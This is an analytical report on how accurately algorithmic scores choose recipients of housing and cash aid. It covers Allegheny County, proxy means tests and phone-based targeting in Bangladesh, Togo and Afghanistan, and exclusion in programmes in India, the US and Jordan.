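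Allegheny County replaced an interview-based assessment with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a set of machine-learning models that use county records. The original version predicted three events in the next 12 months: a jail booking, a mental health hospital stay and four or more emergency room visits. It combined the predictions into a score from 1 to 10. None of the three events was homelessness. A new version, introduced in August 2025, also predicts any shelter use or contact with street outreach workers, and this prediction determines half of the score.

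The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports how well the old and new versions rank people by risk. The VI-SPDAT figures come from the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) and reflect the tool's past performance in the county. All the figures are AUCs, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

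| Event in the next 12 months | How common | VI-SPDAT | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health hospital stay | 12% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shelter stay or street outreach contact | 32% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

For five years, the county set priority for housing using a model that predicted homelessness little better than chance. The model was much better at predicting the events its developers had chosen. Even with the new model, the top-scoring tenth or so of people includes only 16% of those who will be homeless again. A perfect model could have included only about 30% of them in a group of that size.

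The new outcome changed who gets priority. Among single adults with the top score, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with scores of 7 or more, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The department explains that 38% of men are recorded as homeless within a year, compared with 26% of women. It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". The shares by race moved by only a few points, so this conclusion is reasonable for race but not for gender.

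The earlier scores had also affected the data. People who had received housing because of a high score were less likely to need a shelter afterwards, so a model trained on them could have linked their high-risk traits to low risk. The analysts therefore trained the new model only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had. The model estimates what will happen to people who are not given housing. If housing removes almost all the risk of further homelessness, as the department believes, this is also a good estimate of how much homelessness housing them would prevent. The same reasoning works for jail and hospital stays only if housing prevents those too.

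#### People whose hardship leaves few records

All four outcomes count contact with an agency. A person can be seriously ill without going to hospital, or sleep in a car without meeting an outreach worker. Records of hospital stays and emergency visits also cover only people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so the department trained the models for those two outcomes on 13,673 assessments rather than the full 18,008. It found that the two groups had similar demographics, but this doesn't show that people outside Medicaid have similar health needs.

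Most of the model's inputs come from the same agencies. Of the 796 variables the analysts considered, 370 describe health care and 246 describe criminal cases or time in jail. Someone who has avoided hospitals, police and shelters may therefore get a low score however difficult their life is. If they keep avoiding them, no bad outcome appears in the data, and the low score counts as correct in an accuracy test.

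*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), a study of another city's services, found that frontline workers' difficulties included clients' reluctance to share information. It also found that client data change over time in ways that limit the validity of predictive models.

Allegheny County has a backup questionnaire for people with too little data, and expects to need it in about 5% of cases. Workers must use it if a person's county record is less than 90 days old, or if the person recently moved to the county, has not lived there consistently or is fleeing domestic violence. They can also use it in other cases, and the higher of the two scores counts. Cheng and colleagues found that workers used it in 399 (18%) of 2,219 assessments of single adults after the 2020 switch. The questionnaire score determined priority in 370 of these, and the two scores were uncorrelated.

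The result suggests that the records were a poor guide for many of the people whose scores workers had reason to doubt. It doesn't show that the main score is wrong for everyone, because workers did not choose these people at random. The 90-day check is also limited, because it shows how long a record has existed, not whether it contains anything useful. A long-term resident who rarely uses services can pass the check, still get a low score, and then depend on a worker noticing the problem.

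The questionnaire's developers built it to predict the original three events, and its AUC for later homelessness is only 0.55. So people with few records still get a score that barely predicts homelessness, the outcome that now determines half of everyone else's score.

#### The case for the county's model

The model ranks people better than the VI-SPDAT on all four outcomes and spares most of them a long interview about painful experiences, which is the county's strongest argument for using it. Staff can also ask for a case discussion when a score does not fit what a person has told them.

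Deaths provide a further check on the score because they don't depend on whether someone sought help. In an earlier validation, the 10% of people with the highest predicted risk were about twice as likely to die within a year as everyone else. Under the 2025 update, 4.4% of people with scores of 8 to 10 died within a year, compared with 4.5% under the original model. The score therefore reflects some real danger as well as service use, but these death rates don't show how many people in danger had low scores.

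The evidence on race is less favourable. The VI-SPDAT tended to give Black clients lower scores than white clients, while the model's scores were similar for both groups. But Cheng and colleagues, who include one of the model's developers, found that the racial gap in who received services did not clearly shrink. Before the switch to the model, 17.6% of assessments of white single adults led to enrolment in a housing programme, compared with 14.5% for Black single adults. Afterwards, the figures were 23.3% and 19.5%. White clients were about twice as likely to be assessed with the backup questionnaire, and they more often met other priority criteria, such as long-term homelessness. The pandemic began shortly before the switch, which makes the effect of the switch harder to isolate.

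The county is also studying an outcome closer to what housing is meant to prevent, a long stay in a shelter. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, an undated brief from the department, describes a model that predicts this outcome when someone enters a shelter. Most people leave within weeks without housing support, but more than 40% of those the model places at highest risk remain homeless for an extended period. The department estimates that using the model to allocate housing would prevent 120% more shelter days than following federal priority criteria. However, shelter days don't include nights that people spend outside or with friends.

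## How accurate the scores have been in cash programmes

The most complete field comparison comes from Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. In 2023, the charity GiveDirectly and the Bangladeshi government began a programme there to give about $300 each to the 22,000 poorest households, 21% of the total. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of finding these households: a proxy means test (PMT), phone-based targeting and community-based targeting.

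### Three methods tested on the same households

The researchers judged each method against consumption per person, which interviewers measured in detail for 5,006 randomly chosen households. The PMT predicted consumption from 45 traits, including household size, roof material and ownership of a fridge. The phone model used 1,578 measures of phone use, such as the average top-up and the number of people someone calls, taken from the records of all four mobile operators in the area. The researchers trained both models on three quarters of the sample, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. For the community method, groups of 12 to 25 residents met to rank the households in their neighbourhood by socio-economic status. They knew that the lowest-ranked 20% would receive a small payment.

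| Method | Poorest 21% found (recall) | Poorest 21% missed |
|---|---|---|
| PMT | 52% | 48% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | 58% |
| Index of assets | 40% | 60% |
| Phone-based targeting | 32% | 68% |
| Community-based targeting | 26% | 74% |
| Poverty map of local areas | 24% | 76% |
| Lottery | 21% | 79% |

The proxy means test (PMT) found about two and a half times as many poor households as a lottery would, and the phone score found about one and a half times as many. GiveDirectly used the phone scores to allocate the $300 payments, so on these figures the programme missed about two thirds of the households it was meant for.

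The proxy means test (PMT) had an R² of 0.38, and the recall formula gives the same 52% for that value. National PMTs often do better. Aiken and colleagues cite R² values of 0.53 in Indonesia and 0.66 in Peru, and suggest that theirs was low because living standards vary less within such a small area. Their PMT was otherwise close to a best case, because they trained and tested it on the same fresh survey and used any trait that improved its predictions, including ones that families could easily misreport.

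The test may be unfair to the community meetings, because socio-economic status is broader than consumption. Residents were more likely than the PMT to select widows and widowers, for example. But this explains only part of the gap. The researchers also compared each ranking with how well off people felt relative to others in their village. On that measure, the meetings did about as well as the phone score, and the PMT did better than both. The order also stayed the same when the researchers looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, which was closer to the task they had given residents.

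Phone scores, like PMTs, are less accurate in places where most people are similarly poor. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared phone-based predictions with survey data in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by an asset index, was 0.59 in a national sample from Togo but only 0.20 among rural households in one Afghan province. In the national samples from Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 20% to 70% higher across the whole country than within urban or rural areas alone. Part of a national score's accuracy therefore comes from telling urban households from rural ones, which doesn't help an agency choose between neighbours in a poor district.

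The same study found that phone records were much worse at predicting food security (correlations of 0.17 or less) than wealth. A phone score would therefore be a poor way to choose recipients for a programme against hunger, even in a country where it predicts wealth fairly well.

### Whether machine learning itself reduces the misses

The phone model and the PMT use different data as well as different algorithms, so the gap between them doesn't show whether machine learning helps. A better test is to train several algorithms on the same data. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues did this with the 45 traits in the PMT:

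| Algorithm | R² | Poorest 21% found |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.38 | 52% |
| Ordinary regression | 0.38 | 51% |
| Regression that adds one trait at a time | 0.37 | 51% |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 48% |

LASSO is a linear regression that shrinks the weights and drops traits that add little. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can capture more complicated patterns than any of the regressions, but it did slightly worse. Recall typically varied by about 3 percentage points from one random split to another, so the one-point difference between LASSO and ordinary regression has no practical importance.

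The random forest might have done better with more tuning, because the researchers tried only forests of up to 100 fairly shallow trees. But the result matches the World Bank's test on African surveys, where the choice of algorithm usually made little difference. With a few dozen household traits and a few thousand households to learn from, ordinary regression seems to capture nearly all the useful information.

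The data made a much larger difference than the algorithm. The ten-question scorecard in the Bangladesh test is a simple points system that its developers had calibrated on a national survey from 2016–17. It found 42% of the poorest households, ten percentage points more than a machine-learning model with 1,578 phone-based inputs, trained on new local data. The scorecard's questions cover things closely related to living standards, such as the walls of the house and the highest school grade anyone in the household had completed. The phone measures were only weakly related to consumption. The most informative one, the average top-up, had a correlation of 0.19 with it.

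Flexible algorithms are more useful when the data consist of many weak signals like these. In the four-country study, Aiken and colleagues used about 2,000 measures of phone use. Random forests and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, were about equally accurate. LASSO did worse, except in some countries when the researchers had very little training data. Accuracy improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and more slowly after that.

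Gonzales Martinez and Cooray improved on their baseline in Indonesia by grouping similar neighbouring districts, training a separate model for each group and adding information about nearby places. The baseline was also a set of machine-learning models, and they didn't give an ordinary regression the same information, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of geography than for the value of machine learning. Their exclusion error of 20% can't be compared directly with the errors in Bangladesh because the target groups differ in size. A lottery would miss 60% of their target group, the poorest 40%, but 79% of the poorest 21%, the target group in Bangladesh.

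### Choosing recipients when no household data exist

Togo's government lacked the household data to use a PMT for Novissi in 2020. It could select whole areas, or select people by their occupation in the voter register or by their phone records. In two tests, Aiken and colleagues compared how many of the poorest 29% each option would miss.

The first test covered the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, where Novissi was expanding. The second simulated a programme for the whole country.

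| Method | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons | Missed in the national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-based score | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation group | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupations | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| PMT | not tested | 37% |

The ground truth differed between the two tests because the pandemic limited what the researchers could measure. In September 2020 they had to survey people by phone, and a full set of consumption questions was not practical. They asked about easily reported traits instead and used a PMT to estimate each person's living standard. The first test therefore has no result for the PMT, which was its ground truth. For the national simulation, they could use a 2018–19 survey in which government interviewers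 had measured consumption in person.

In the poorest cantons, the phone score clearly did better than the other options. Novissi had originally paid people in informal occupations, because lockdowns had stopped many of them from working. That rule suited its purpose, but it would have reached fewer of the poorest people than a lottery. Choosing the people who spent least on calls and texts was barely better than a lottery. This supports the use of machine learning, because the phone model must have drawn on useful information in other kinds of phone use.

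The 53% figure probably understates the share of truly poor people the phone score missed. The PMT explained about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the rank correlation between the phone score and the PMT was 0.38. Unless phone records capture hardship that the PMT misses, the recall formula implies that the phone score would have missed about 60% of the people with the lowest consumption, compared with about 70% for a lottery.

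The phone score had no such advantage in the national simulation. Giving the money to agricultural workers, the poorest occupation group, would have missed slightly fewer poor people than the phone score, and giving it to people in the poorest cantons would have missed only slightly more. Where people live and whether they farm predict poverty well across a whole country, but less well in areas where nearly everyone is poor and many people farm, so phone records add more in those areas. An agency with a national programme should therefore test such simple rules before it asks operators for phone records.

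The PMT missed 37% in the national simulation, 13 percentage points fewer than the phone score. But Aiken and colleagues warn that this result may substantially overstate how well a real PMT would do, because they trained and tested it on the same survey. Togo would also have had to visit every household to use one. Both evaluations included only people with phones, and neither counted those who failed to register.

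Consumption surveys contain errors too. *A very poor means test?* reports that these errors raised the measured rate of targeting mistakes by 10% to 34% with a poverty line of $1.25 a day. They had little effect when the target was a fixed share of the population, such as the poorest 30%, because they did little to change households' ranks. That is mildly reassuring about the results from Bangladesh and the national simulation in Togo, although the Tanzanian experiment showed that reporting errors can still distort how small households rank against large ones.

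### How badly off the missed households are

A survey in Afghanistan also recorded hunger, savings and mental health, which gives some idea of how badly off the missed households are.

Afghanistan's Targeting the Ultra-Poor programme supported 7,500 very poor households between 2015 and 2018. Villagers first ranked local households by wealth. Staff then checked which of the lowest-ranked met at least three of six criteria, such as having no productive assets or no adult man with an income. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2020) used the resulting "ultra-poor" label as the ground truth for 535 households with phones in some of the poorest villages of Balkh province. The survey had deliberately oversampled ultra-poor households. They made up 27% of this sample, and each method could select the same share.

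The phone score found 42% of the ultra-poor households, compared with 49% for an index of assets and 45% for surveyed consumption. Consumption was the standard for judging scores in Bangladesh, but in this programme, ranking households by consumption would have missed 55% of those the programme considered neediest. The phone score's exclusion error of 58% therefore reflects disagreement about how to define poverty as well as the limits of phone data.

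With all three methods, the ultra-poor households that missed out had, on average, better food security, more savings and access to banking, and better mental health than the ultra-poor households selected. None of the methods had used these measures. The households selected by mistake were worse off on them than other households without the ultra-poor label. This suggests that many of the errors involved borderline cases, or households that the programme itself might have misjudged.

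The finding only slightly weakens the criticism of the scores. The missed households were better off than other ultra-poor households, but the comparison doesn't show that they were better off than the households that took their places. The missed households were still very poor. Even among households without the ultra-poor label, 62% were below the national poverty line. The phone score missed only about 85 ultra-poor households in this sample, and an average for such a small group could hide some that were destitute.

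The three methods' mistakes overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, so whether a household missed out depended heavily on the method. Combining all three data sources raised the AUC to 0.78, from 0.73 for assets alone. In Bangladesh, adding phone records to the PMT did not generally improve accuracy, perhaps because the PMT already contained most of the useful information.

All these Afghan results leave out households without phones. When Aiken and colleagues added these households in realistic numbers and ranked them last for aid, the phone-based method was only marginally better than a lottery.

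### Exclusion counted across whole programmes

The tests in Bangladesh, Togo and Afghanistan mostly measure errors in the scores alone. The widest recent count of exclusion from real programmes is by Kidd and Athias, who examined 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries for Development Pathways, a consultancy. They ranked households by consumption or income, after subtracting the benefit, and set the target group equal to the programme's actual size. If a programme reached 8% of households, for example, they counted how many of the poorest 8% it missed.

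In Kidd and Athias's main comparison, only six of the 29 poverty-targeted programmes and registries reached more than half of their intended recipients. They call the results a "mass failure of poverty targeting". By contrast, Georgia's universal pension missed about 1% of older people, and Mongolia's universal child benefit missed 2% of children.

The main reply is that small budgets make much of this exclusion unavoidable. Grosh and colleagues argue that when a programme cannot afford to cover everyone who is poor, a poor person whom the score wrongly rejects is no worse off than one left out for lack of places. Without more money, a programme can reach more poor people only by giving fewer places to people who are not poor.

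One of the two measures that Kidd and Athias use is the share of the poorest fifth that a programme misses, which is high for a small programme however accurate its targeting. Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme covered 8% of families, so it would have missed 60% of the poorest fifth even with perfect targeting. It actually missed 79%, so its size accounts for about three quarters of the exclusion.

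It works less well against the other measure, because the target group shrinks along with the programme. Small programmes still have a harder task, and the recall formula can show how much of the error this explains. The table below lists eight programmes from the study that use a PMT. The last two columns give calculated results for a lottery and for a PMT with an R² of 0.5, each with the same number of places as the programme.

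| Programme | Coverage | Target group missed | Lottery would miss | PMT with R² of 0.5 would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 46% | 84% | 46% |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 48% | 77% | 41% |
| Colombia, Familias en Acción | 23% | 60% | 77% | 41% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net | 20% | 70% | 80% | 43% |
| Pakistan, Benazir | 8% | 73% | 92% | 55% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7% | 82% | 93% | 57% |
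| Ghana, LEAP | 1% | 95% | 99% | 73% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | 57% |

Peru's programme did as well as the formula predicts for a fairly good PMT, and the Philippine one did nearly as well. The others did much worse, and Guatemala's was no better than random selection. Small size therefore explains part of the high exclusion in Pakistan and Ghana, but leaves much of it unexplained. The figures for the smallest programmes are also uncertain, because a national survey includes few of their recipients.

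Some of the gap comes from weaker scores, and some from problems unrelated to the model. Kidd and Athias note that Pakistan's PMT survey interviewed only 85% of households and Indonesia's only 40%. Some of the counted errors may also come from changes in families' finances between the scoring and the later survey used to check it.

Brown and colleagues avoided these complications in their African study by simulating PMTs on survey data, with no budget cuts or lost applications. They still found that standard PMTs help filter out people who are not poor but exclude many who are. The R² values ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. If a programme has enough places for the poorest fifth, the recall formula gives exclusion errors of about 53% for Ethiopia and 35% for Burkina Faso. A PMT can therefore miss a third to a half of its target group even if the programme is large enough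 and runs perfectly.

Devereux, Masset and Sabates-Wheeler reviewed the evidence on methods of choosing recipients and concluded that accuracy depends mainly on how well an agency designs and runs its method. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which used a simple means test, supports this. Its exclusion error was 44% at 14% coverage, the lowest of the poverty-targeted programmes that Kidd and Athias studied. They attribute much of its success to the quotas that Brazil set for each municipality.

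According to Brookings' *Bureaucratic solutions to problems of targeting social assistance*, social assistance in lower-middle-income countries reaches only 54% of the poorest fifth. The causes listed in the article include small budgets and officials' fear of being accused of fraud. Officials may be investigated for paying someone ineligible but usually not for turning away an eligible family, so they concentrate on keeping ineligible people out and tolerate high rates of exclusion.

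## People lost through old data, missing records and registration

The records and procedures around a score can also cost people a benefit, sometimes before any model has scored them. In Togo, a person had to pass six filters to get money from the rural expansion of Novissi. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people passed each one:

| Filter | Share who passed | Group measured |
|---|---|---|
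| Registered to vote | About 87% | Adults |
| Had a phone | 65% (85% of households had at least one) | People in a 2018–19 national survey |
| Had used the SIM card recently | 72–97% | People who registered |
| Tried to register | About 40% | Registered voters in the eligible areas |
| Completed registration | 72% | People who tried |
| Selected by the phone score | 47% | Poorest 29% of surveyed phone users |

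The government used voter cards to identify people and establish where they lived. The model also needed a record of at least one outgoing call or text between March and September 2020, but 27% of the SIM cards used to register had none. Only about 2.5% of Togo's phone numbers are new in a typical month, so some people had probably bought a SIM card in order to register, and others may have used a spare one. People registered through a short menu of questions that worked on a basic phone but required some reading. They needed four attempts on average, and 28% of those who tried never finished.

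Multiplying the six rates gives a bad estimate of the share of poor people Novissi reached, because the filters overlap. For example, the 40% who tried to register are a share of all registered voters in the eligible areas, including those who had no phone and so could not have tried. Multiplying by phone ownership as well counts their exclusion twice. The resulting estimate is between 6% and 10%, depending on which figures are used for phone access and recent use.

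Aiken and colleagues therefore used their 2020 phone survey to follow the same people through the steps. These are the results per 1,000 people:

| Step | Everyone surveyed | Poorest 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had a voter card | 997 | 998 |
| Tried to register | 453 | 604 |
| Completed registration | 348 | 475 |
| Selected by the phone score | 164 | 288 |

Nearly everyone in this survey of phone users had a voter card, which suggests that many adults without cards had no phone either. The poorest people were more likely than others to try to register, so registration itself helped target the benefit. The score also worked better among registrants, selecting 61% of the poorest, compared with 47% of the poorest people in the whole survey.

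Of every 1,000 of the poorest people, the programme missed 712, and about three quarters of those (525) were lost before the score selected anyone. With a perfect score and the same number of places, the programme could have reached up to 475 of every 1,000 of the poorest. If everyone had registered and the score had stayed the same, it would have reached about 470, but it would have needed places for 290 of every 1,000 people overall instead of 164.

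The figure of 288 is probably too high for poor people in general. Only 35% of the sampled phone numbers led to a completed interview, and people who agree to a 40-minute phone interview may also be more willing to register. Using programme records, Aiken and colleagues estimated that about 35% of voters with scores below the cut-off tried to register, compared with 60% in the survey. The two estimates use different definitions of poverty, which may explain part of the gap. The survey also left out people without phones. In rural Togo in 2018–19, half of individuals and 23% of households had no phone.

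### People without a score

An agency that ranks people by score has to decide what to do with those it cannot score. In the Bangladesh test, Aiken and colleagues placed them last in line. The phone model had no score for 6% of households. About 2% had given no phone number or had not agreed to let the researchers use their records, and the other 4% had no match in the operators' data. The community meetings also left 0.4% of households unranked, and when the researchers asked people privately to rate their neighbours, 2% of households went unrated because nobody knew them well enough.

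Placing unscored households last probably did little harm in Bangladesh. Households without phones were no poorer than others on average, and the phone score missed about two thirds of poor households. If 6 of every 100 poor households had no score, scoring them would have identified only about two of the six.

The same rule, ranking households without matching phone records last, would have done much more harm in Togo. In the 2018–19 survey, the researchers could not match 32% of households to phone records. Households that gave no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Among households that gave a number, those without matching records were also poorer than the rest. A national programme using this rule would therefore probably have excluded at least a third of the poorest households, however good its model was. In Afghanistan,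 ranking households without phones last removed nearly all of the phone score's advantage over a lottery.

Placing unscored people first would keep them from being missed, but it would reward anyone who registered with a new SIM card. A backup assessment, like Allegheny County's questionnaire, removes that incentive but still has to measure need reasonably well.

### How scores go out of date

A score can go out of date in two ways. The facts about a household may change, for example when a working adult leaves or a child is born. The link between those facts and poverty may also change. If solar panels become cheap enough for poor villagers to buy, owning one is no longer a sign that a family is comfortable, and a model trained before prices fell will overestimate the living standards of families who have just bought one.

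Aiken and colleagues tested the effects of old models and old phone records in Togo by using them to score people from the 2020 survey. The sample included only people whose phone numbers had also been active in 2019.

| Method | Poorest 29% found |
|---|---|
| New model, new phone data | 51% |
| Old model, new phone data | 46% |
| Old model, old phone data | 44% |
| Poorest prefectures | 43% |
| Poorest cantons | 34% |

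Using a model and data that were about 18 months out of date reduced precision, which equals recall in this test, by 5 to 7 percentage points, a relative fall of 10% to 14%. That removed most of the phone score's advantage over choosing the poorest prefectures, although even the oldest version did much better than choosing the poorest cantons. Old phone data would also have left more people without a score, because 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

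The old model's age may not explain the whole loss. The researchers trained it on an in-person national survey and the new model on a phone survey of poor rural areas, so the new model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of people it was tested on. The pandemic also began between the two surveys, so people's circumstances may have changed more than usual.

In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured how proxy means tests (PMTs) lose accuracy over longer periods. They used surveys that returned to the same households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They trained a PMT on one round of each survey, then compared its predictions with what other households from the same survey consumed in later years. With up-to-date data and places for 30% of households, the average exclusion error was 37%. Their preliminary estimates show it rising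 by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.

Programmes typically go five to eight years between updates. After five years, the average exclusion error would be about 46%. The error rose by anywhere from 0.8 percentage points a year in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, though some of the samples were small. The surveys also couldn't capture the exclusion of households formed after a registration drive, which are missing from the registry altogether.

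Outdated household data did about three times as much damage as an outdated model, so retraining the model alone leaves most of the problem in place. Updating the data is also harder, because it means visiting every household in the registry again, while retraining requires a survey of only a few thousand. Aiken and colleagues estimate that most of the real programmes they examined should update both every one to three years.

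In the national Togo simulation, a new PMT had a 13-point lead over the phone score. If the PMT lost 1.7 points a year, that lead would disappear in about eight years, assuming the agency kept the phone score current. This is easier than keeping a PMT current because phone operators collect the records continuously, but the agency would still need regular surveys to retrain the model.

Community rankings may become outdated more slowly than proxy means test (PMT) scores. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso by Hillebrecht and colleagues, in which a PMT did better at first but fell behind community-based targeting after one year. One reason was that the communities gave more weight to traits that predicted future poverty. The result probably doesn't apply where the PMT starts far ahead. In Bangladesh, the PMT found twice as many of the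 poorest households as community meetings did, and it would take many years for outdated data to erase that lead.

More frequent visits can't fix a score whose inputs barely respond to a crisis. When a drought or job loss cuts a family's income, its house, assets and level of education may stay the same for months. According to a World Bank blog post on estimating poverty rates from such traits, every kind of model then fails in a similar way, because the drop in living standards never appears in the data. A proxy means test (PMT) relies on the same traits, so even a family interviewed yesterday can have a score that reflects its life before the crisis.

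### Records matched to the wrong person

Governments can avoid some home visits by linking databases they already hold. But linked data can be wrong even when every record is current, because the software may attach one person's records to someone else.

In 2016, Telangana, a state in southern India, introduced a system called Samagra Vedika to check applicants for welfare. It combines data from several government databases into a profile of each resident. Among other things, the state used it to check who could have a ration card, which entitles a household to subsidised grain. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reports that officials still had to verify applications physically, and also check whether the system approved the applicant. They could accept its result, or overrule it by giving reasons and evidence. For an official with a large caseload, accepting a rejection was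 therefore less work than questioning it.

When databases share no reliable identity number, linking software generally compares details such as names and addresses, and treats two records as the same person's if they are similar enough. Accepting weaker similarity finds more true matches but also joins more records that belong to different people. If a cleaner has the same name as a nearby shop owner, a false match can make the cleaner appear to own a business. If the software wrongly recorded assets for even 0.5% of 2 million poor households, 10,000 of them could lose their food rations.

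Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, though press reports vary and Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the figure at 2.1 million. The total includes any cards that belonged to ineligible households, so it is not the number cancelled by mistake. The main complaint in court was that the state had cancelled the cards without first giving the holders a chance to respond.

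A petition on behalf of the card holders failed in Telangana's High Court, which reasoned that it could grant no relief because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India (2022) called that decision "cryptic" and ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cancelled cards. Chowdhury (2022), in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, reports that the judges told the state, "It is not a luxury litigation", and reminded it that the case concerned people who depended on rations.

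At least five women also took their own cases to the High Court. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that in November 2023, 19 months after the Supreme Court's order, the High Court found two of them eligible for food. They still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

The Supreme Court heard that officials had considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card, and it asked Telangana's chief secretary to explain how the cancellations had happened. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state was using the Samagra Vedika software again in January 2024, this time to assess new applications. Responsibility is split between governments. The Supreme Court linked the cancellations to a central government directive from 2016, while India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution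 has told parliament that identifying ineligible cards is the states' job.

Outsiders have struggled to find out how often the software matches the wrong records. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit it but could not get access, and Posidex Technologies, the private company that runs it, did not answer the Reporters' Collective's questions. David Nolan argues in Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder to investigate and leaves people with little access to remedy. The court cases confirm that some eligible people lost their food, but do not show how common this was or how many of the errors came from false matches.

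### Denied without a finding of ineligibility

In the United States, many people lose food assistance although no official has found them ineligible. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy groceries, uses an ordinary means test in which applicants attend an interview and document their circumstances. People who don't complete these steps receive what is called a procedural denial.

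Cook, Cox and East studied about a decade of records from one state. Officials there denied 35% of new SNAP applications for procedural reasons, more than they denied for ineligibility and almost as many as they approved, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' September 2026 summary, *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. A similar share of people who started registering for Novissi, 28%, never finished, although SNAP applicants can get help from a caseworker.

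Some SNAP applicants who drop out may have realised that they don't qualify, so the procedural denial rate is not an exclusion error rate. The evidence from renewals is stronger, because those households had already qualified once. Officials denied 32% of renewals for procedural reasons, and people with no earnings had similarly high rates even though most were probably still eligible. Many of them were older, ill or caring for someone.

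SNAP's work requirements made procedural denials more common. The overall denial rate was 65% when the requirements applied and 60% when the government waived them, and procedural denials accounted for the entire difference. Families who lose SNAP this way often have to apply again, which costs the state more than renewing their benefits. A more accurate estimate of their income would not have helped them, because their cases ended before anyone decided whether they were poor enough to qualify.

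## Three national programmes: Jordan, Indonesia and Britain

In a national programme, errors in the score, a shortage of places and failures at registration happen at once, so it is hard to tell how many people the score itself excludes. Official figures from Indonesia and Britain make it possible to separate some of these causes. Jordan has published much less about its score, and the fullest outside account comes from a human rights organisation.

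### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's government launched a cash transfer called Takaful in May 2019, partly to protect poor families from economic reforms that removed fuel subsidies and raised sales tax. The World Bank helped pay for it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the agency that runs the programme, chooses recipients. Families receive between 40 and 136 dinars (about $56 to $192) a month, depending on their size and on circumstances such as disability or old age.

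The head of the household applies, usually online. About 80% of the information on the form comes from the National Unified Registry, which links the records of 37 government agencies, including those that register vehicles and businesses. The applicant supplies the rest, such as informal income and living expenses.

The Fund then screens applicants in two stages. In the first, it removes households that fail basic rules. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household can't work for the state or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. Owning a car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231), also rules a family out. In the second stage, the Fund estimates the income and wealth of the remaining households from 57 indicators and ranks them. It enrols the poorest first and works up the list until the places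 run out. Everyone else gets a message saying they are "not among the poorest".

In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the Fund had to turn away at least 70% of applicants, however well it ranked them. Some of those turned away were probably ineligible, so 70% is not an exclusion error rate. The International Labour Organization has estimated that all of Jordan's social assistance schemes combined reach less than 10% of households and less than a third of those officially classed as poor. The official poverty rate was 15.7% in 2018 and 24.1% in early 2022. If 10% of households get help, even a perfect ranking could reach only about 64% of poor households at the 2018 rate and 41% at the 2022 rate. The schemes reach fewer poor households than that, so the shortage of places explains a large part of the exclusion, but not all of it.

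#### What Human Rights Watch found

The Fund modelled its formula on a proxy means test (PMT). It refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". According to a government description, the method sorts poor households into ten layers with 100 sub-layers each. Human Rights Watch showed this description to two AI researchers. One, Alex Hanna, could not tell whether an algorithm had learned the weights from data or officials had set them by hand. The description also mentions a World Bank simulation in which the method matched households' poverty levels well, but it gives no error rate.

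Two of the Fund's income rules can make a poor family look better off than it is. The Fund rejects applications in which expenses exceed income by more than about 20%. It introduced this limit after many applicants reported high spending and no income. It also uses an applicant's declared income instead of its own estimate whenever the declared figure is higher.

Abdelhameed, a father of two who worked in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month. His rent, bills and other costs came to about 460 dinars, and relatives abroad sometimes helped to cover the gap. For the form to accept his true costs, he would have had to claim an income of about 380 dinars. If the formula had correctly estimated his income at 250, the false figure would have replaced that estimate. He understated his expenses instead. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had overstated their income or understated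 their expenses to get the form accepted.

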